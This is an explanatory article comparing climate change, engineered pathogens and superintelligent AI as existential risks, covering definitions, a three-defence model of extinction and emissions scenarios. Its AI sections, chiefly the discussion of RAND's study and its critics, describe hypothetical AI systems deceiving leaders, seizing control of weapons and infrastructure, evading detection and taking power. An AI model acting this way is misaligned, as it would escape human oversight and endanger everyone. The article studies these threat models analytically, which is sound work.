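# Climate change, synthetic biology and superintelligent AI as existential risks: a comparison of the science

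## What an existential risk is, and how the three threats came to bear the name

An existential risk is a danger that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers introduced the term in the early 2000s, and politicians, protesters and technology executives now use it too. Three dangers dominate the discussion: climate change, engineered organisms, and artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Scientists disagree about how likely any of these is to kill everyone. They also disagree about what "existential" covers, so a climate scientist and an AI researcher may use it for very different events.

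### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity. A danger's scope is personal, local or global, depending on how many people it affects. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if they die or are permanently crippled. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

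The words about potential have caused most of the later difficulty, because they include futures in which nobody dies early. Bostrom reworded the definition in 2013 to cover "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Applying the word "desirable" requires a judgement about what a good future is. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers more than humanity, which matters for AI. If machines replaced people and flourished, intelligent life from Earth would continue without any humans. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Bostrom's wording but deliberately writes of "humanity" instead, following the philosopher Toby Ord. On that reading, extinction risk is the chance that no humans remain alive, and existential risk also includes the chance of a permanent and drastic loss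 of humanity's potential.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term. In a 2008 book, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used it to mean the chance of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, though most people might survive it. They set no exact threshold, but suggested that ten million deaths would be enough to qualify and ten thousand would be too few.

Suppose that a plague kills nine people in ten, leaving some 800 million, roughly the world's population in 1750. That would clearly be a global catastrophe, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it is not extinction if even a small population survives. Whether the catastrophe was existential would depend on what the survivors' descendants managed over the following centuries, so nobody could classify it for a long time. Bostrom thought their recovery uncertain. Industrial society may already have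 used up the easily reached coal, oil and ore that they would need to start again, though good records of what their ancestors had built would help. Some specialists instead define existential risk by the number of deaths. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) quote an expert who sets the threshold at 5 billion and says that anything less "is not existential but is really terrible". By that definition the plague, with more than seven billion dead, would be existential even if the survivors' descendants recovered.

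A permanent world dictatorship need not kill anybody, so it poses no extinction risk in itself, but its permanence makes it a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from it, but the same regime would count as terminal if surveillance made it impossible to overthrow. However, his list also includes a world government that merely stops technological progress, though somebody content with a stable, low-technology world might not call that a disaster.

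Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, presses this point against Ord, who defines an existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential" and leaves the content of that potential to a "Long Reflection", a worldwide conversation that might last centuries and would begin only once humanity was safe. People would then have to protect something that they cannot define until they have protected it. The objection is a good one against borderline cases such as the comfortable, stagnant world state. It has less force against extinction, which closes off every potential that anyone has proposed. (Kemp also objects to the idea, in Bostrom's later work, that humanity's potential lies in the greatest possible technological power.)

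Climate scientists most readily use the word "existential" for the disappearance of a low-lying island state under the sea, but this case fails all three tests. The state's people may number only in the tens of thousands, most of them could move, and the rest of humanity would go on much as before. In Bostrom's scheme the danger is local, and it is terminal only if the loss of a state and its homeland counts as the end of a people.

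Because of borderline cases like these, some authors want to narrow the term. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that existential risk should mean chiefly the risk of extinction, because that is what people arguing about AI mostly have in mind. The same paper finds that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably in one article. The proposal would make the AI debate clearer, but it would exclude the dictatorship from the definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps the wide term but divides it into irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and does not rank these by a single measure of damage. This division is more useful for comparing threats, since the probability of losing control is not the same as the probability of everybody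 dying.

### Three threats on one list

People warm the planet mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air. How far temperatures rise depends on future emissions and on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the science, puts the likely range for climate sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C. In 1988 a conference in Toronto declared climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war", and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper of 2000, listed catastrophic climate change among the "extinction risks". Bostrom was less alarmed in his 2002 paper, which classed moderate warming as an endurable danger. The paper also listed eleven sudden ways for the world to end, ranked roughly by probability, and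 put runaway warming, which may have made Venus so hot, last.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms or genetic material not found in nature. Methods that speed up work on vaccines could also produce an engineered pathogen, a disease agent that people have deliberately altered or built. Bostrom ranked this danger fifth and imagined a "doomsday virus" that would spread for a long time before its victims fell ill, and then kill most of them. Biologists have since added another possible threat, mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would have molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all known life, so immune systems might fail to stop them.

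"Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth on Bostrom's list, just above the virus. Superintelligent AI means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all mental work. The fear is that its makers will fail at alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims they intend. In Bostrom's example, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. El Louadi's critical study *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the full argument to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and to Bostrom's book of 2014. In this argument, an AI improves its own design, and each better version improves the next, until an "intelligence explosion" has produced a superintelligence whose aims turn out to be lethal. El Louadi finds that the same steps underlie two 2025 publications,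 *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which forecast humanity's end or obsolescence within about a decade.

Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, and it has no data behind it. It put the three threats in one class, but not all the researchers who study them accepted that grouping.

### How each field uses the word

Climate scientists mostly did not use the term. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) report in *The existential risk space of climate change* that the word "existential" does not occur in the IPCC's fifth assessment. The sixth assessment's volume on impacts uses it in three contexts: sea-level rise on small island states and low coasts, losses that no adaptation can prevent, and relocation that deprives people of their sense of place, identity or citizenship. None of these concerns the survival of the species. Politicians have used the word more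 freely. Joe Biden spoke in 2021 of the "existential crisis of our time", and the leaders of small island states had been using such language for much longer. Young climate activists use it too, but Huggel and colleagues interpret this more as a demand for fundamental change than as a prediction about extinction. They find that "existential" in public debate tends to mean whatever the IPCC would call a high or very high risk.

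They therefore propose a definition that works at every scale. A risk is existential if it threatens the existence of some subject, which may be a person, a community, a nation state or humankind. The threat must be to survival or to basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter; a loss of well-being does not normally qualify. By this standard, the 2021 floods in western Europe were existential for the people who died and for some small communities in Germany, but not for Germany as a whole. The definition can also cover the case of Indigenous people in the Andes, who have told researchers that their community would no longer exist once its glaciers had gone.

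This is a fair account of how islanders and mountain villagers speak. It also makes "climate change is an existential risk" almost automatically true, because heat and floods already kill people. Readers learn little from that claim unless they are told whose existence is at stake, so Huggel and colleagues insist that anyone who uses the term must state the scale they mean.

Kemp goes further and argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question. One objection is to careless writing. Scientists have described warming above 5°C as "beyond catastrophic", and above 6°C as "an indisputable global catastrophe", in peer-reviewed papers that neither define the phrases nor explain how mass death would follow. The other objection concerns the meaning of risk. Kemp draws on definitions that *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out, and treats risk as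 the likelihood of a bad outcome, which depends on the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how they respond. On this view, extinction risk is the total risk a whole society faces over a given period, and climate change can only be an extinction threat, meaning a major contributor to that total.

Kemp illustrates this with a story that begins in 2075. The world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool it. The spraying raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out and wrecks the spraying system, and temperatures rise sharply within decades. Meanwhile, an altered smallpox virus has escaped from an abandoned laboratory. The last human dies near Dunedin in New Zealand, malnourished and scarred by smallpox. It would be hard to say which of these hazards killed humanity.

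The yes-or-no question does look hopeless after that, but a better question is how much the total risk of extinction would fall if the warming stopped. Kemp also asserts that no single hazard is likely to cause human extinction directly. That is an empirical claim that no definition can settle, and people who fear superintelligent AI believe that it is a counterexample. In a direct pathway, one threat kills everyone by itself, while in a contributory pathway, a threat weakens humanity so that something else can cause its extinction. Kemp's story describes an entirely contributory pathway.

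Specialists in dangerous diseases chose their own term, "global catastrophic biological risks". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), defined these as events in which a biological agent leads to a sudden and widespread disaster that governments and private organisations could not control even by acting together. The agent may be natural, deliberately released or escaped from a laboratory. The definition lists damage to economies, governments and security alongside suffering and death. It sets no death toll and does not mention extinction, and a future influenza pandemic could qualify. In a comment on the definition, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that people might well fail to recognise such an event at the start, even if it went on to kill 100 million.

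Some in the field use stronger language. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) define the same class of events as ones that could severely damage civilization, "potentially jeopardizing its long-term survival". In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write about human extinction from bioweapons, though they grant that its probability may be low.

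In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and found little agreement on what counts as a global catastrophic biological risk. The interviewers first described a global catastrophic risk as something that could affect the whole species or radically change the course of civilization, then asked for a biological example. The answers still ranged from the 1918 influenza and the Black Death, which most experts named, to Ebola, malaria and HIV, which some did. Those who brought up engineered agents thought them more likely to do permanent damage, because humanity had recovered from every natural pandemic so far. Several experts disliked the phrase itself. One feared that listeners would "roll their eyes", and others preferred the word "pandemic".

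AI researchers showed no such reluctance. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of two companies building the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement was kept short because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find the most severe risks difficult to talk about and a short text might open up discussion.

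The statement is so short that it commits its signers to very little. It gives no pathway, probability or date, so people who disagree about all three could sign it. It is decent evidence that well-informed people take the prospect of extinction seriously, but not of how extinction would happen. It also leaves out climate change without giving a reason. In it, AI researchers compared the risk from AI to nuclear war, as the Toronto conference had done with climate risks 35 years earlier.

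### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Within weeks, the editors of *Nature* objected, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that tries to answer them, quotes their verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The objection is that public attention is limited and extinction is speculative, whereas biased automated decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation are already hurting people. Critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products cause now.

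The worry that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems predates ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from "the pressing issues of the day". Several disease experts raised a similar worry about biology, telling Schoch-Spana and colleagues that global catastrophic biological risk sounded like a rich country's preoccupation. One described the reply from poorer countries as "we care that our kids are dying from infectious diseases".

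Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection for AI with three online survey experiments, whose hypotheses they registered in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants outside the control group read five news headlines with their opening lines. Depending on their group, these were all about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. All participants then rated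 how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

People who had just read about extinction did not, on the whole, care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which counts against the objection. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

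The second experiment produced one contrary result, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for a few to look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. The contrary result was most likely a fluke, but a cautious reader would want another replication.

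Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but, surprisingly, rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred. This suggests that many of them did not take the word "extinction" literally.

The experiments addressed a narrower question than the one the critics raised. They measured what members of the public reported after reading five headlines, not after years of such coverage. They also did not test legislators, editors or research funders, whose limited time and budgets may force them to choose between present and long-term risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

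Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) object to extinction language for a different reason. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce any lasting public mobilisation over AI, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the story to their own lives. In the evidence they assemble and in their own tests of campaign messages, concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

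## What it would take to kill everyone

A disease that killed 99.99% of the about eight billion people alive today would be far worse than any plague on record, but it would still leave 800,000 survivors. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, makes this calculation in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the possible causes, calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats acting together.

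### Who would be left

In biology, a "minimum viable population" is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for a given period. A small group can die out from bad luck that a large one would survive, such as a failed harvest, a run of births of one sex or inherited disease among the children of relatives. The number needed depends on how long the group must last, how much risk one accepts and who the survivors are. For example, four thousand people of all ages in one farming valley have better prospects than four thousand who will never meet. Vermeer gives no source for "a few thousand".

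If the disease killed the same share of people everywhere, the 800,000 survivors would average one for every 190 square kilometres of land. Iceland would have about 40 of them, and a city of ten million about 1,000. But real catastrophes kill unevenly. The same death toll could come from a disease that killed nearly everyone on the continents but missed a few remote islands, leaving whole communities there with their farms, boats and midwives. So the percentage killed is a poor guide to whether the species survives.

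To cause extinction directly, a catastrophe must get to the people who are hardest to reach. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three ways this could happen. The danger could be present everywhere that people can live, like a poison spread through the whole atmosphere. People could carry it, as they carry infections, but it would then have to get to isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in disaster shelters. If it spread in neither of these ways, somebody would have to hunt the survivors down, because the chance of it reaching everyone by accident is negligible.

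Specialists disagree about whether to build more refuges. Karim Jebari has proposed self-sufficient, permanently staffed underground refuges, while Nick Beckstead has argued that they would add little to the protection that isolated peoples, submarines and existing shelters provide. Beckstead's argument is reasonable for a fast epidemic, which a submarine crew might wait out at sea. It is weaker for a catastrophe that ruins harvests for years, because the crew would have to return for food and isolated peoples depend on the same weather as everyone else. A shelter helps against a deliberate pursuer only while its location stays secret.

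### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe extinction as the failure of three defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all. Response keeps it from growing into a global one, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible. A threat has to get past all three, so the probability that it causes extinction within some period is a product:

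p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered pathogen has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of going global, and that a global one has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, that an engineered pathogen kills everyone this century.

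| | c | g | e | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Better prevention | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better response | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Better resilience | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |

Halving any one factor halves the probability of extinction, but equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. Taking half a point off e halves the probability, while taking half a point off c lowers it by only a fortieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and almost impossible to reduce, since the damage is global from the start, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food for survivors. Where every defence has a decent chance of working, a large enough budget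 should cover all of them, because the cheap improvements to any one defence soon run out.

The multiplication is valid even if the defences don't fail independently, because g and e already take the earlier failures into account. But halving one factor halves the total only if the others stay the same. If health agencies learned to contain half of the outbreaks that would have gone global, but only mild ones that humanity would have survived anyway, g would fall to 5%. The remaining outbreaks would be worse on average, so e would rise to 2%, and the probability of extinction would still be 1 in 5,000. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out interactions between defences, such as travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Errors multiply too, so if each of the three estimates is twice the true value, the result is eight times too high.

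Climate change, engineered disease and AI would get past these defences in different ways. Greenhouse gas emissions are hard to prevent because they come from billions of people, who may not know how much damage they are doing or may fail to agree to stop. An epidemic starts small, which gives health authorities a chance to respond early unless a long incubation period hides it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and then wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. In this scenario, there may be little time to respond, and resilience is weaker than usual because an intelligent attacker can anticipate where people will hide.

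### What fails, and who is exposed

Even with a value for e, we still need to know what would kill people. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) analyses each scenario by the critical system that breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disrupting it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supplies and health services. Damage can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, or through transport and digital networks. The human failures include short-term thinking by individuals, bad incentives inside institutions and unresolved conflicts between states.

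In their asteroid example, the critical system is the global food supply, the means of spread is dust that blocks sunlight around the world, and the failure is the lack of any technology to deflect the asteroid. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could damage the food supply in much the same way, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three and may deserve more attention than a study of any single hazard would suggest. The scheme can also separate similar cases. A pandemic that begins because governments neglected veterinary surveillance and one caused by a laboratory accident may attack the same organs and spread through the same airports, but preventing them requires different policies.

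The scheme covers catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity, and most of its systems matter more to the survival of billions of people than to the survival of a few thousand. A collapse of electricity and water supplies could empty the cities but would matter much less to people who had never had either.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue that researchers tend to start with the hazard, picturing a single event with a definite route to killing everyone, and so pay too little attention to vulnerability and exposure. With a disease, the pathogen is the hazard, contact with it is exposure, and lack of immunity is a vulnerability. The response also matters, since a vaccination campaign can improve the outcome and a panicked government can make it worse. Liu and colleagues call it unhelpful to focus on explosive catastrophes that could kill all humans at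 once. This is good advice for reducing risk, because vulnerability is often easier to change than the hazard. Extinction is no easier to bring about on this view, however, since exposure still has to be almost universal or the survivors have to be unable to recover.

### Direct and contributory pathways

A threat on a contributory pathway only has to weaken the three defences that a threat on a direct pathway must break through. Suppose that global warming could never kill everyone by itself, but that it caused conflict between governments and food shortages, which raised c, g and e for the invented pathogen by a quarter each. The probability of extinction would nearly double, from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,560.

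Disasters do combine in this way on a smaller scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Past mass extinctions may have involved a similar combination. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the asteroid impact 66 million years ago devastated an environment that vast volcanic eruptions had already stressed.

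Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that the connections of the modern world increase the danger. They use the term "amplification" for the process by which a shock causes far more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Air traffic, which can carry a disease to every continent, grew from two billion passengers a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall. Trade works similarly, since it makes up for a local crop failure but can spread a large disruption everywhere.

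This explains convincingly how a shock could kill billions. It explains less convincingly how the last few thousand people would die, because those who depend least on world trade are best placed to survive its collapse. The paper doesn't need to explain those last deaths, because it is about global catastrophe, for which it uses the death of a tenth of humanity as its benchmark.

Arnscheidt and colleagues use "latent risk" for a danger that present conditions create but that becomes active only in some future state of the world, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe. In Kemp's story of 2075, for example, a virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory only after society has broken down. How much such dangers add to the risk of extinction depends largely on how long the survivors stay weak. If they rebuild within a few centuries, a rare natural disaster is unlikely to strike before they recover.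 If they never rebuild, they remain exposed to every later disaster that a technologically advanced society could have avoided. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat a permanent collapse as an extinction risk, though extinction might take thousands of years to follow. They regard the likelihood of such a collapse as an open question.

### RAND's test of the case for extinction by AI

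*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, applies the demanding definition of extinction to AI, so the collapse of society does not count. Vermeer, who wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician, gave their hypothesis in *Scientific American* as "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They expected it to hold because humans are adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet, but not whether it would try.

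The nuclear case came out as the least threatening to the species, and the RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered a government that gives AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI that deceives leaders with false messages or manipulated technical data, and an AI that gains unauthorised control of the systems involved. It then considered the worst case, in which an AI fires all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess, and concluded that some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

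They could not rule out the pathogen case. Vermeer writes that engineered disease could probably come close to killing everyone it infected, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to reach them or kill them by other means while society was collapsing. The Sociable quotes the report's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

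The heating case was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. The team thought that people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can also make far more potent heat-trapping gases that stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's part in such a scheme is unclear. A human group that somehow made enough of these gases in secret would not need an AI.

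The team used these cases to derive four capabilities that an AI would need: having extinction as an objective, controlling key physical systems such as weapons or factories, persuading or deceiving people for long enough to escape detection, and operating without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Overall, the report concludes that extinction by any of the three routes is implausible unless an actor intends it, and that even then the actor would face severe constraints. It also accepts that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone.

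Two of the four requirements are open to question. The Sociable's account of the heating case lists only three minimum capabilities, omitting survival without human maintainers. The omission makes sense because long-lived gases would keep heating the planet after the AI that released them stopped working. The need for a lethal objective is also doubtful outside RAND's three routes. In Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, people die as a by-product. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar fear, that an AI indifferent to human survival might transform the environment for its own purposes. RAND gives good reasons to think that its three routes could not lead to extinction by accident, but those reasons do not extend to routes it did not examine.

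The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, made a broader version of this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that RAND had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods people already know. The point is fair, since a study of known methods can show that they are difficult but cannot show what unknown methods could do. But the objection also makes the claim of danger almost impossible to test. A reader commenting on the article asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed.

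The Observatory also objects that an AI could take power first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in power, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time, and the survivors on whom RAND's argument relies would have nobody to protect them. The same commenter replied that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone.

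The Observatory is right that the order matters. RAND's pathogen case already includes hunting down survivors, which RAND considers a serious obstacle because the machines would stop once the people who maintained them had died. An AI that already ruled could make people keep the power stations running until it could replace those workers, and could take centuries to kill everyone. In the three-defence model, e would then depend mostly on what the AI chose to do. But the argument depends on an AI being able to seize and hold power, and Rotterdam is weak evidence for that. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and other armies drove it out five years later.

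## The case that climate change could end humanity

The argument that climate change could end humanity has four premises: people may keep emitting large amounts of carbon dioxide, the climate may respond strongly to it, strong warming may kill billions of people, and the deaths may continue until nobody is left. Climate scientists and energy modellers have studied emissions and the climate's response for decades and know a good deal about both. Far fewer people have studied what a very hot world would do to human societies, and almost nobody has studied how it could kill the last few thousand survivors.

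### How much carbon dioxide people may emit

Climate modellers feed their models emissions scenarios, which are assumed paths of future emissions, not forecasts. For about 15 years, much of the most alarming research relied on a scenario called RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, the 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre.

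The emissions scenario RCP8.5 dates from 2011, when emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was still expensive. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place it at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no new climate policy. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, coal use grows fivefold, and motor fuel is made from coal once oil has run out. Its designers meant it as a worst case, but the energy modellers who write the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them communicated badly, and many people came to present it as "business as usual".

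In April, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the seven scenarios that climate models will run for the next IPCC assessment. None has emissions as high as SSP5-8.5. They judged emissions that high implausible given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, give no probabilities, and warn that the real future could fall outside their range.

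The new top scenario, called High, is designed to be "as high as plausible". In it, nationalism and trade barriers spread, governments abandon their climate policies, and the price of renewable energy no longer falls as fast as it has recently. People burn more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, though less than the larger amount that higher prices or better technology might make available.

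The April paper used placeholder figures. The final versions followed in July and are lower still. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, counts only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he gives totals to 2100 of 7,380 billion tonnes for SSP5-8.5, 4,349 billion for the placeholder version of High and 3,438 billion for the final one. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) includes emissions from land use, counts from 2024, and gives about 7,600 billion tonnes for SSP5-8.5 and 3,820 billion for High. On either count, the top of the range has fallen by about half.

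Donald Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its climate projections were wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, replied that modellers write new scenarios for every round of simulations and that this round had been planned for years. Schmidt also defends the old worst-case scenario as a research tool. When ice-sheet modellers used it for Greenland, none of their models simulated ice loss as fast as satellites and other instruments had measured, so driving the models with an exaggerated climate may have given a more realistic result than using a moderate one.

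Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the energy modellers to leave damage from climate change out of High, because researchers who later estimate that damage would otherwise count it twice. The economy in High therefore keeps growing and burning fuel however hot the planet gets. A civilization collapsing from the effects of warming would burn much less. Emissions already in the air would go on warming the planet, but the drop in new emissions would make the very highest temperatures harder to reach.

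### How strongly the climate responds

Each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly the same amount, so the effect of a given concentration is approximately:

warming = S × log2(C/C0)

S is climate sensitivity, C is the new concentration, and C0 is the pre-industrial concentration, about 280 parts per million (ppm). The logarithm gives the number of doublings, so the warming equals S at 560 ppm (one doubling) and twice S at 1,120 ppm (two doublings).

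In SSP5-8.5, carbon dioxide reaches about 1,135 ppm in 2100. The High scenario has no single concentration, because the most advanced models will now calculate it from the emissions, but it can be roughly estimated. Every 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that stays in the air adds 1 ppm. If 60% of High's 3,820 billion tonnes stayed there, and oceans and plants absorbed the rest, the concentration would rise by about 295 ppm, from 420 ppm in 2023 to about 715 ppm.

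| Climate sensitivity (S) | SSP5-8.5: 1,135 ppm, 2.02 doublings | High: about 715 ppm, 1.35 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 5.0°C | 3.4°C |
| 3°C | 6.1°C | 4.1°C |
| 4°C | 8.1°C | 5.4°C |

The 60% is a guess. With 50% the middle figure for High would be 3.7°C, and with 70% it would be 4.3°C.

These figures are for equilibrium warming, not warming by 2100. The Earth would reach them only if the concentration stayed at that level for the centuries the deep ocean needs to warm fully. The formula also ignores other influences, such as methane, which warms the planet, and sulphur pollution, which cools it. Hausfather ran the full scenarios through FaIR, a simple climate model, and found that the High scenario warms the world by 3.3°C in 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. In the same model, SSP5-8.5 gives about 4.7°C, and the Medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 policies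 and add none, gives 2.9°C.

Warming of more than 4°C by 2100 is still possible. The climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate of 3°C, or warming may weaken the forests, soils and oceans that now absorb carbon dioxide, leaving more of it in the air. *New global emission scenarios*, from Utrecht University, where Van Vuuren is a professor, claims that warming could "easily" exceed 4°C if either happened. "Easily" fits the placeholder version of High better than the final one. Hausfather's range implies a chance of somewhat more than one in ten, and only if governments follow the High path. Under Medium, the chance is about 3%. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which uses a different model, gives similar results, with warming at the end of the century ranging from 1.2 to 4.2°C across the new scenarios, compared with 1.2 to 6.1°C across the old ones.

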